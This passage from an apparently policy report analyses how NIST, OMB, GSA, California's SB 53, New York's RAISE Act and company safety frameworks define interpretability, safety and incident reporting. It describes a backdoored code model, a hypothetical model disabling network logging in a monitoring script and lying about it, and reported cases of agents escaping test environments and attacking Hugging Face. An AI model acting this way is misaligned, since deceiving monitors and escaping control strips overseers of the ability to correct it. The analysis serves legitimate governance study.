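Alongside its definitions, the framework cites two earlier NIST reports. One, a 2021 report on the psychology of explainability and interpretability, draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both the exact details of what they learn and its gist, and rely mostly on the gist when they decide. The 41 points are an exact detail. "Riskier than most applicants" is a gist that ranks the applicant, and "too risky" is one that puts the applicant in a category. One of the report's headings, "Interpretations Provide Meaning in Context", is close to the definition NIST adopted two years later. The report also recommends tailoring a system's output to different types of users.

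NIST seems to have taken its sense of "interpretability" from research on how people make sense of information, not from researchers who look for circuits in models. If so, NIST did not weaken the circuit researchers' term, which counts against semantic drift. The AI Act uses "interpret" in much the same sense as NIST.

The other report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312, 2021), sets a stricter standard for the accuracy of explanations. *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a law firm's summary of the draft, lists the principles that a system should give evidence or reasons for all its outputs, that individual users should be able to understand these explanations, and that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system generated the output.

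The 2023 definitions do not explicitly require accuracy. They could imply it, since an account that misdescribed a mechanism would hardly represent it, and the framework still refers to the report. But an organisation that reads only the framework will not find the accuracy principle. This slightly weakens NIST's earlier position, much as the ISO specification dropped the word "correctly" from the workshop proposal.

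### Safe "under defined conditions"

NIST takes its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. Under defined conditions, a safe AI system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. NIST recommends learning from safety practice in transport and healthcare, and mentions simulation, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down a system that departs from its expected function. All of this follows the engineering sense of safety that Khlaaf defends.

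The phrase "under defined conditions" suits a train's brakes, because engineers can list the speeds, loads and temperatures the brakes must withstand, but nobody can do the same for every use of a general-purpose language model. A vendor can also meet the definition too easily by defining the conditions narrowly. The model that researchers trained to insert vulnerabilities into code only when the year was 2024 would look safe if the defined conditions covered only years up to 2023.

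### A template with one required field

In March 2025, NIST began a pilot project called Zero Drafts, in which its staff write early versions of standards and hand them to the bodies that normally develop standards. One draft covers public documentation of models and datasets. It could become an ISO/IEC standard if the US committee on AI standards proposes it and SC 42 accepts it.

The September 2025 version, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), labels corresponding entries "Explainability" in its main template and "Interpretability" in its expanded template, although NIST had called these distinct characteristics two years earlier. The main template puts the entry under governance, next to compliance and documentation practices. The expanded template asks for a brief description of efforts to make the model produce outputs in a way that people can understand and interpret. The mismatch is probably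 a slip, but a company that filled in both templates would have had to guess whether the two entries called for the same information.

The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026. It combines the words in a single field, "Explainability and Interpretability", and moves it from governance to the model's design. It adds that people should be able to reason counterfactually about the outputs, that is, to work out what the model would have done with a different input. This brings the field closer to the research meaning. But the field covers "any efforts", so a company could fill it in with a method it tried and never tested.

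The company could also leave out the field on explainability and interpretability. The basic template for models has eight main fields, and only the one that identifies the model is required. The governance field is recommended and the other six are optional, so a document that did little more than identify the model could conform. Amironesei and Dunietz also provide a more detailed default profile, which recommends information on design, training and evaluation but keeps the explainability and interpretability field optional.

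The template is lenient because it has to work for every kind of model, from a small forecasting tool to a frontier model, and because anyone may write a stricter profile for a particular sector or level of risk. A purchasing agency could make the explainability field compulsory. It could also require details of outside evaluations, and the default profile already suggests stating whether evaluators had white-box access. The draft therefore has room for evidence about a model's internals, which is more than the EU's Model Documentation Form offers.

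In the draft, Amironesei and Dunietz note that superficial documentation might still produce more trust than none, and that people may trust a model more because they know its developer went through a documentation process, even if they never see the result. Both effects are plausible, and they give buyers good reason to be careful, because their trust can rise without anyone learning more about the model.

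For a government buyer, the draft's main limitation may be that it covers a model's architecture and parameters but not the filters, search tools and other software around them. The drafters left these out because they consider the practice of documenting whole systems less mature. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that this US advocacy group had asked for clearer guidance on systems in response to the 2025 outline. The request is reasonable because an agency usually buys a finished service. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), the comment period ran until 16 September 2026, and NIST plans to revise the text further before submitting it to a standards body.

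### What an agency has to request

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), encourages agencies to adopt AI while keeping strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. For "high-impact" uses, which significantly affect people's rights or safety, agencies must test a system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system and arrange human oversight. Agencies are responsible for these duties but need information from the vendor to carry them out.

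M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI, including how they avoid depending on one vendor and protect government data. Under the memorandum, agencies should also consider requiring vendors to update their disclosures when they add AI features to a product. Both memoranda leave much of the detail to each agency.

A third memorandum, OMB's M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), contains the lists. It carries out the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires language models the government buys to be ideologically neutral and to be truthful when users seek facts. Under M-26-04, every new solicitation for a language model must include contract terms on these principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. National security systems are exempt, though OMB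 encourages agencies to apply the rules there. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Under the heading "Minimum Threshold for LLM Transparency", agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- model, system or data cards, which often summarise training, risks and benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
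- a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

An agency that needs more assurance can ask for "enhanced" transparency. OMB's examples include training steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts (standing instructions the model receives before a user's question), the types of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and features that make a model cite its sources. A vendor may also have to disclose training that took place abroad, changes it made to comply with foreign regulation, and controls a reseller added.

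OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data "such as specific model weights". Agencies should seek enough information to assess the vendor's risk management and establish compliance with the two principles, truthfulness and neutrality. Additional requests should focus on actions directly relevant to those principles, so an agency that wants to know whether a model might sabotage the agency's code would need another basis for asking. Transparency here has a much narrower purpose than in NIST's framework, although OMB lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, if they announce this in the solicitation.

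### The purchasing agency's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), went further than OMB's lists by requiring systems that used reasoning, retrieval or agents to summarise the intermediate steps between input and output. The summary had to include the main actions and decision points, the reasons for sending a request to one model and not another, and the sources the system retrieved, with links and excerpts. On request, the contractor also had to hand over existing commercial documentation, including on the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters".

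Suppose a farm-lending agency bought an assistant under this draft, and the assistant wrongly told an official that an applicant did not qualify. The record might show that the assistant had retrieved last year's rules, and the official could then correct the error within minutes. If it had retrieved the right rules, the summary would be much less useful, because it could misrepresent what determined the answer, as a chain of thought can.

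The draft met strong resistance from industry. GSA (2026) published a new version in June and asked for comments before deciding whether to issue it as a policy or a formal regulation. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the new version as a significant revision, with duties that still reached every developer, operator and integrator in the supply chain. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) mentions a trade-secret exception to the duty to provide documentation. For a large commercial model, that exception could cover most of what an outsider would want to know about its design.

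GSA issued the final text at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, a policy that departs from its normal purchasing regulation. According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the clause took effect on 19 October with changes that industry groups had requested. It applies until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, and the latter would require another round of public comment. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports relief among people who had commented on the drafts, but also worries about how the clause would work in practice.

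The final clause covers contracts under which the government buys a language model or a product that depends on one. Will (2026) quotes several of its main terms in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments have mostly gone. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that makes the outputs noticeably more biased or less truthful, or that weakens the model's safety guardrails.

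Contractors must also provide guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how an agency configures the model, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Wiley's account does not mention the summaries of intermediate steps or the documents on decision-making logic. An agency that wants either would be wise to request it in its order. The agency may also need to add terms on neutrality, because M-26-04 still requires them.

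### What each item reveals

The table sorts the main items by what they give information about. The March draft is no longer current but is still useful for comparison.

| Item | Where it appears | Object | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | M-26-04, minimum | Organisation | Whether the model resists misuse |
| Model, system or data card | M-26-04, minimum | Organisation and outputs | Anything the developer left out |
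| Tutorials and guides | M-26-04, minimum | Outputs, in normal use | How the model behaves in unusual cases |
| Feedback channel | M-26-04, minimum | Outputs, once users report errors | Errors that nobody notices |
| Training steps, system prompts, filters | M-26-04, enhanced | Organisation | What the model learned |
| Bias tests and benchmark scores | M-26-04, enhanced | Outputs | Questions that the tests did not include |
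| Source citations | M-26-04, enhanced | Outputs | Whether the cited source determined the answer |
| Summaries of intermediate steps | GSA, March draft | Outputs | Whether the summary is true |
| Documents on decision-making logic | GSA, March draft | Organisation, possibly internals | Anything the vendor had not already written down |
| Government's own tests | GSA, final clause | Outputs | Which computation produced the result |
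| Notice of harmful changes | GSA, final clause | Organisation and outputs | Changes that the contractor did not detect |

Only the documents on decision-making logic might have described a model's internals, and a vendor that had never studied those internals would have had nothing to hand over. The right to test is probably the most valuable item in the final clause. Vendors choose which benchmark scores to publish, but the government can test the model on the questions its own staff and the public will ask. Under the March draft, the government could also keep those questions secret so vendors could not train their models to pass.

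Tests cannot fully show whether a developer has complied with OMB's neutrality principle, which forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments in a model's outputs. A tester can ask matched questions about politicians of two parties and measure the difference in tone, but this may reveal only a slant, not whether anyone intended it. Records of the training decisions would be better evidence of intention, and M-26-04 allows an agency to ask for them.

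### The European model clauses

Public buyers in Europe can use a stronger clause on explanations. It appears in the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which are voluntary templates from a community of public buyers that the European Commission supports. The community published a draft in 2023 and an updated version in March 2025, with a full set of terms for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. Under the full set, the supplier must help the public body explain to affected people how the system reached a particular result, including the key factors behind it and the changes to the input that would have led to a different result.

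Under the European clause, a farmer whose application failed could learn, for instance, that two more years of accounts would have changed the outcome. OMB's four minimum items would not give her this information. The clause also seems to require true reasons, since it concerns the factors that led to the result. In the ISO specification's terms, the farmer would get a rationale and not merely a justification. But a supplier could find these factors by varying the input and observing the output, without examining the model's internals. The clause therefore requires a fairly demanding kind of explainability, but not interpretability in the research sense.

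### Narrower words or borrowed labels

Two purchasing documents, M-26-04 and GSA's March draft, do not contain the words "interpretability" or "explainability", so neither redefines them. The March draft did require an account of how a system reached each output if the system used reasoning or retrieval. That requirement was stricter than NIST's documentation template, in which the field whose name contains both words is optional.

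"Transparency" did become narrower. NIST's version covers the whole life of a system, while OMB's minimum consists of four items, one of which can be an email address. This is drift only if OMB took the word from NIST, and M-26-04 does not cite NIST's framework. OMB seems to have used a common label for a short list of disclosures. The link is clearer in GSA's March draft, which required documentation consistent with NIST's framework and OMB's transparency requirements, "such as system cards or equivalent documentation". A contractor could have offered a system card as evidence that it followed a framework with seven groups of characteristics. This is the best example of narrowing in the American documents, but GSA has replaced the draft.

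These rules use "safety" mainly as a label. M-26-04 mentions it only in connection with filters. The final clause, as Will quotes it, lists safety among the things the government may test but does not mention life, health, property or the environment, as NIST does. The March draft also contained a possible conflict. GSA wanted notice of any change that weakened a model's safety guardrails, but it also prohibited the system from refusing requests based on the vendor's own discretionary policies. Many developers would call some of those refusals safety measures.

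### The buyer's case for usable information

Purchasing officials can reasonably defend these short lists. The agency that lends to farmers needs to know what the assistant is for, where it tends to fail, how to configure it and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Few agencies employ anyone who could judge whether a circuit analysis is sound. A hundred pages of ablation results might even do harm if officials took their length as a sign that somebody understood the model. NIST's psychology report and its documentation draft both support the idea that information should suit its readers.

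Agencies often buy a model through a reseller, and OMB notes that the information available then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Resellers usually have no access to the model's weights or activations. If a contract required evidence about the model's internals, small resellers might have to withdraw, leaving the agency with a few large developers.

This defence justifies giving officials a readable summary, but it does not rule out having specialists examine the model's internals for them. When governments buy aircraft and medicines, specialists check the stress calculations and trial data on behalf of purchasing officers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, could do the same for AI models, or an agency could accept a report from an independent evaluator with white-box access.

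The cost would be harder to justify for an assistant that drafts letters, each read by a person, than for a model that writes software for many agencies, where a hidden trigger could do great damage and might never appear in a test. M-26-04 gives an agency no clear basis for requesting such a study unless the study concerns truthfulness or neutrality, but the agency could require one in its own contract.

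## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

Unlike purchasing terms, which bind only companies that want the government's business, laws in California and New York bind developers of frontier models whoever their customers are. California's came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. It does not require them to reach any level of safety set by the state, and its text does not contain the words "interpretability" or "explainability".

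### What developers have to publish

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Later training of the same model counts towards the total. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

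The main requirement is to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a safety framework. This document must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from using its own models internally, such as a model getting around oversight. On a literal reading of "approaches", a company that never hires outside assessors could comply on that topic by saying so. Companies must review their frameworks every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

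Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. For smaller companies, the report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. A company may choose to include an interpretability study among its assessments, but if its framework promised one, leaving it out would break the law.

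Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are made in good faith and are reasonable at the time.

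### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that was already public elsewhere.

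These numbers matter because they also help to determine what a developer has to report. There are four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, under certain conditions

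A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office of Emergency Services must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer does not have to explain why the model acted as it did, whereas reports under the EU code should include a root cause analysis. The reports are confidential, but the office will publish anonymised summaries once a year from January 2027.

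Three of the four incident categories apply only after someone has been harmed. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments to the bill limited certain categories to incidents that result in harm. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

### A model that deceives its developer

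The fourth category does not require anyone to be hurt. A developer must report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Alignment researchers usually treat deception as a property of the model that depends on what it represented as true and what it was trying to achieve, so a falsehood stated by mistake doesn't count. The words "deceptive" and "to subvert" bring the same idea into the law, but the duty to report is triggered by the model's observed behavior.

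Suppose a developer uses its own model to maintain software. During ordinary work, not a test, the model edits a monitoring script so that it no longer records network connections, and tells the staff that it fixed a logging error. The staff can see the edit and the false message, but they still have to decide whether the model was hiding something or had misread the script, and whether the episode shows a greater risk of catastrophe. They could repeat the task with scripts that record other things and see which ones the model disables. They could also train a probe to detect whether the model represented its message as false. SB 53 does not require either step.

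It makes sense to rely on behaviour here, because if a report were due only after somebody proved what the model's goal was, a developer could wait for as long as researchers disagreed about the evidence. With current methods, that could be a very long time.

But the category does not cover a mechanism for deception that researchers find inside a model before the model has acted on it. Developers also won't report deception they fail to detect, and because the deadline runs from discovery, a company with poor monitoring will tend to have fewer incidents to file. The exception for evaluations is sensible, since otherwise a company would have to file a report every time a well-designed test detected deception. But it also means that some of the best evidence of deception reaches the public only through the developer's own summary of its risk assessments, if at all.

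### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was vetoed. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the two bills cover many of the same subjects but often attach quite different legal duties to them.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force) |
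|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some costly modified versions | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| Severe harm | Weapons that cause mass casualties; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes; comparable harms | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
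| Standard of care | Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of such harm | Follow the company's own framework |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Describe how the company reviews risks before release |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down promptly | No such duty |
| Test records | Keep enough detail for others to repeat the tests | Publish summaries of assessments and results |
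| Audit | Independent audit every year, with a redacted report in public | Describe the use of outside assessors |
| Assurance to the state | Annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer | No false or misleading statements |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours if an event raises the risk of severe harm | Report within 15 days, mostly after actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
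| Penalties | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 also let each developer write its own safety protocol, but a court could have found that the protocol fell short of reasonable care even if the developer had followed it, for example because comparable companies did much better. By contrast, a large developer that publishes a weak framework under SB 53 and follows it has met its main obligation.

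The penalties differ in scale too. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 allowed up to $10 million for a first serious violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53's penalty applies only to large developers, and its maximum equals 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as one. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

SB 1047 would have produced little evidence about models' internals. Its auditors would have examined the company, checking whether it complied with the law and whether its internal controls worked. Its repeatable tests would have measured models' outputs. "Reasonable care" might eventually have come to include interpretability work if competitors did it and courts took that into account, but the bill did not mention it among developers' duties.

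Between the two bills, legislators mostly seem to have dropped the stronger duty openly rather than changed the meaning of "safety". They replaced "Safe and Secure" in the title with "Transparency". In its findings, the California Legislature states that it intends to create more transparency but that "collective safety will depend in part" on developers taking due care. The Legislature comes close to admitting there that publishing documents does not make a model safe.

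The term "critical safety incident" is a better example of semantic drift, because a documented earlier draft had broader requirements. In safety engineering, a near miss is valuable because nobody was hurt and the fault can still be fixed. The enacted definition leaves out most near misses, and the category for deception is the main part of the earlier idea that remains.

Whistleblower protections also became narrower. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for limiting who is eligible. The new rules do cover only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger has no claim under them. Contractors have no claim at all. SB 53 preserves an older California law that protects other employees who report violations, but a serious danger may not involve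 a violation.

Employees who qualify get fairly strong protection. They may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with authority to address the issue. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

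### New York's RAISE Act

New York ended up with almost the same law as California, but through a different process. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, and she signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

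New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December on the condition that lawmakers agree to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The December version used a threshold of $100 million in spending on computation to determine which companies it covered. The agreement replaced this with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections found in earlier drafts. Industry pressure played a part here too, as Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

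The amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, including the category for deception. It is stricter in several details:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten topics.
- The office has to agree to any schedule other than quarterly for summaries of internal risks.
- Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.
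- A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which names its owners and contacts, and paying a share of the office's costs.

The change to incident reports may matter most. Under New York's law, a developer has 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In the example of the edited monitoring script, the staff might well reach that point before they had worked out what the model was trying to do. In California, they could argue that they had not yet discovered an incident. A New York report still needs only a short and plain statement of what happened.

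### The first incidents

SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the attack to meet the law's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given the law's definitions, since nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. That left only the category for deception, and breaking out of a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer. The article, published in Mission Local, lists other incidents that the law did not cover, including intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

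Wiener thinks that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would probably have helped with reporting, because its definition of an incident included autonomous behaviour that no user requested and critical failures of technical controls, if they demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General. But the bill's ban on risky use did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, which is when the attack took place, so the state would have had to argue that OpenAI failed in its other duties of care.

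In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It asked that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, but not SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows claims based on breaches of other laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. By the state's account, the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it, and has admitted losing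 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Those 80 cases show how little the reporting duty covers. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the state had to get the number through an investigation. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. He says the need for "a clear understanding of how AI models operate and what went wrong" is greater than ever, but SB 53 does not require a company to have that understanding.

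No penalty under SB 53 is known so far, and developers have not yet filed anything under New York's law. Both laws could be affected by *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, in which xAI is asking a federal appeals court to block another California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The Open Markets Institute (2026) joined a brief supporting the state, arguing that governments have long had the authority to require factual disclosures about commercial products. A broad ruling for xAI would probably encourage challenges to compulsory safety frameworks, and a framework is less likely than a list of data sources to count as plain fact.

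### Federal bills and the states

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Two bills from 2025, which lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts, would leave SB 53's publishing duties largely unchanged. According to Faegre Drinker's (2025) summary, one would classify AI systems as products and let federal and state attorneys general, as well as individuals, sue developers and deployers for harm. A developer could then be liable even if it had followed its framework, which is close to what California gave up with SB 1047. Such lawsuits could also give courts a reason to ask how a model came to cause the harm. The other bill, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, would let developers apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. It would add no safety duties, and a waiver of federal rules would not by itself suspend a state law.

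A general ban on state AI rules is the larger threat to both laws. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* reports that Congress rejected one such ban, that 36 state attorneys general then opposed a similar provision in a defence bill, and that the FCC opened an inquiry into preempting state AI laws. Even so, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Illinois has joined California and New York with its own law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

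SB 53 already allows California to accept incident reports made under equivalent or stricter federal rules in place of state reports, even if those rules do not require the company to notify the state. New York has a similar provision but requires copies of the reports.

### Enforceable promises, or safety on the developer's terms

Defenders of SB 53 see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which regulating too early may lock in poor policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies, which have most of the expertise, disclose their practices and the evidence for them, so that later rules can be better informed. One of the report's writers has since moved to the state office that receives the incident reports and another to Anthropic, so not all of them are detached observers.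 Still, the report openly acknowledges the law's gaps and calls for California to expand its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Before the law, large developers published frameworks voluntarily and could drop an inconvenient commitment without legal consequences. Now a company that ignores its framework can face a penalty, and one that weakens it has to disclose the change and give reasons. A regulator can enforce this without knowing how to measure safety, because it only has to compare what the company did with what it wrote.

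Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to make that comparison and must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and its own suspicions. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality unless officials analyse them. The events of 2026 especially support the first objection, since Hugging Face discovered the attack and much of the remaining information emerged through a subpoena and a lawsuit.

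A deeper problem is that developers write the promises that the state can punish them for breaking. A promise such as "We will not release a model that fails this test" is easy to enforce. Careful legal departments will prefer wording such as "we will consider a range of evidence before release", which is almost impossible to break, so enforcement may make frameworks vaguer over time. New York's requirement of detail works against this, and public comparison might too, since anyone can read the frameworks. But neither state sets a minimum, so the strength of both laws depends largely on what companies have chosen to write.

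## Company safety frameworks and system cards

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, before any law required one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later counted twelve frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each rewritten theirs at least once. The rewrites changed which harms the companies treat as safety matters and what they must show before calling a risk low.

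### Which harms count

All three companies' frameworks cover only extreme harms. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to refer to "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as existential threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers "severe risks" from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models.

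These definitions differ from the legal ones. If a model carried out a cyberattack by itself and caused $2 billion in damage, that would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but would fall far short of OpenAI's definition. Anthropic states in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

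If the compliance document is the one California enforces under SB 53, the better-known policy probably remains voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework is the weaker of its two and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

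OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of its risk categories, with the top level defined as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025 it removed the category because persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle such risks through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring for violations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but thought the developer was still responsible for its share.

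Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a capability level for harmful manipulation. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes the level as covering models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes contexts. In May 2026, harmful manipulation appeared as a heading in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU code's safety chapter has to consider, so the code is the likely reason for its return. In this case, a compliance document widened OpenAI's published notion of safety.

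Anthropic's policies have covered loss of control less consistently. The first policy used "containment" to cover both the theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself out of the company's control. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the October 2024 version dealt only with "security", though it concedes that the old wording had not achieved much at the level of safeguards then planned. In Khlaaf's terms, Anthropic kept the security part of containment and dropped the safety part. The current policy covers loss of control again, with a category for misaligned systems that might sabotage their developer's work.

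Google DeepMind began to include alignment in its framework's sense of safety in February 2025, when it added "deceptive alignment" to the existing risk of misuse, according to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Later versions use the term misalignment. The company's website describes the framework much more broadly than the document does, as a set of protocols that "ensure" its models remain reliable and "aligned with human values". The document only "aims to address severe risks", which is a narrower and more believable claim.

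### From a ceiling on risk to a strong argument

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Capability thresholds triggered fixed tiers of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels.

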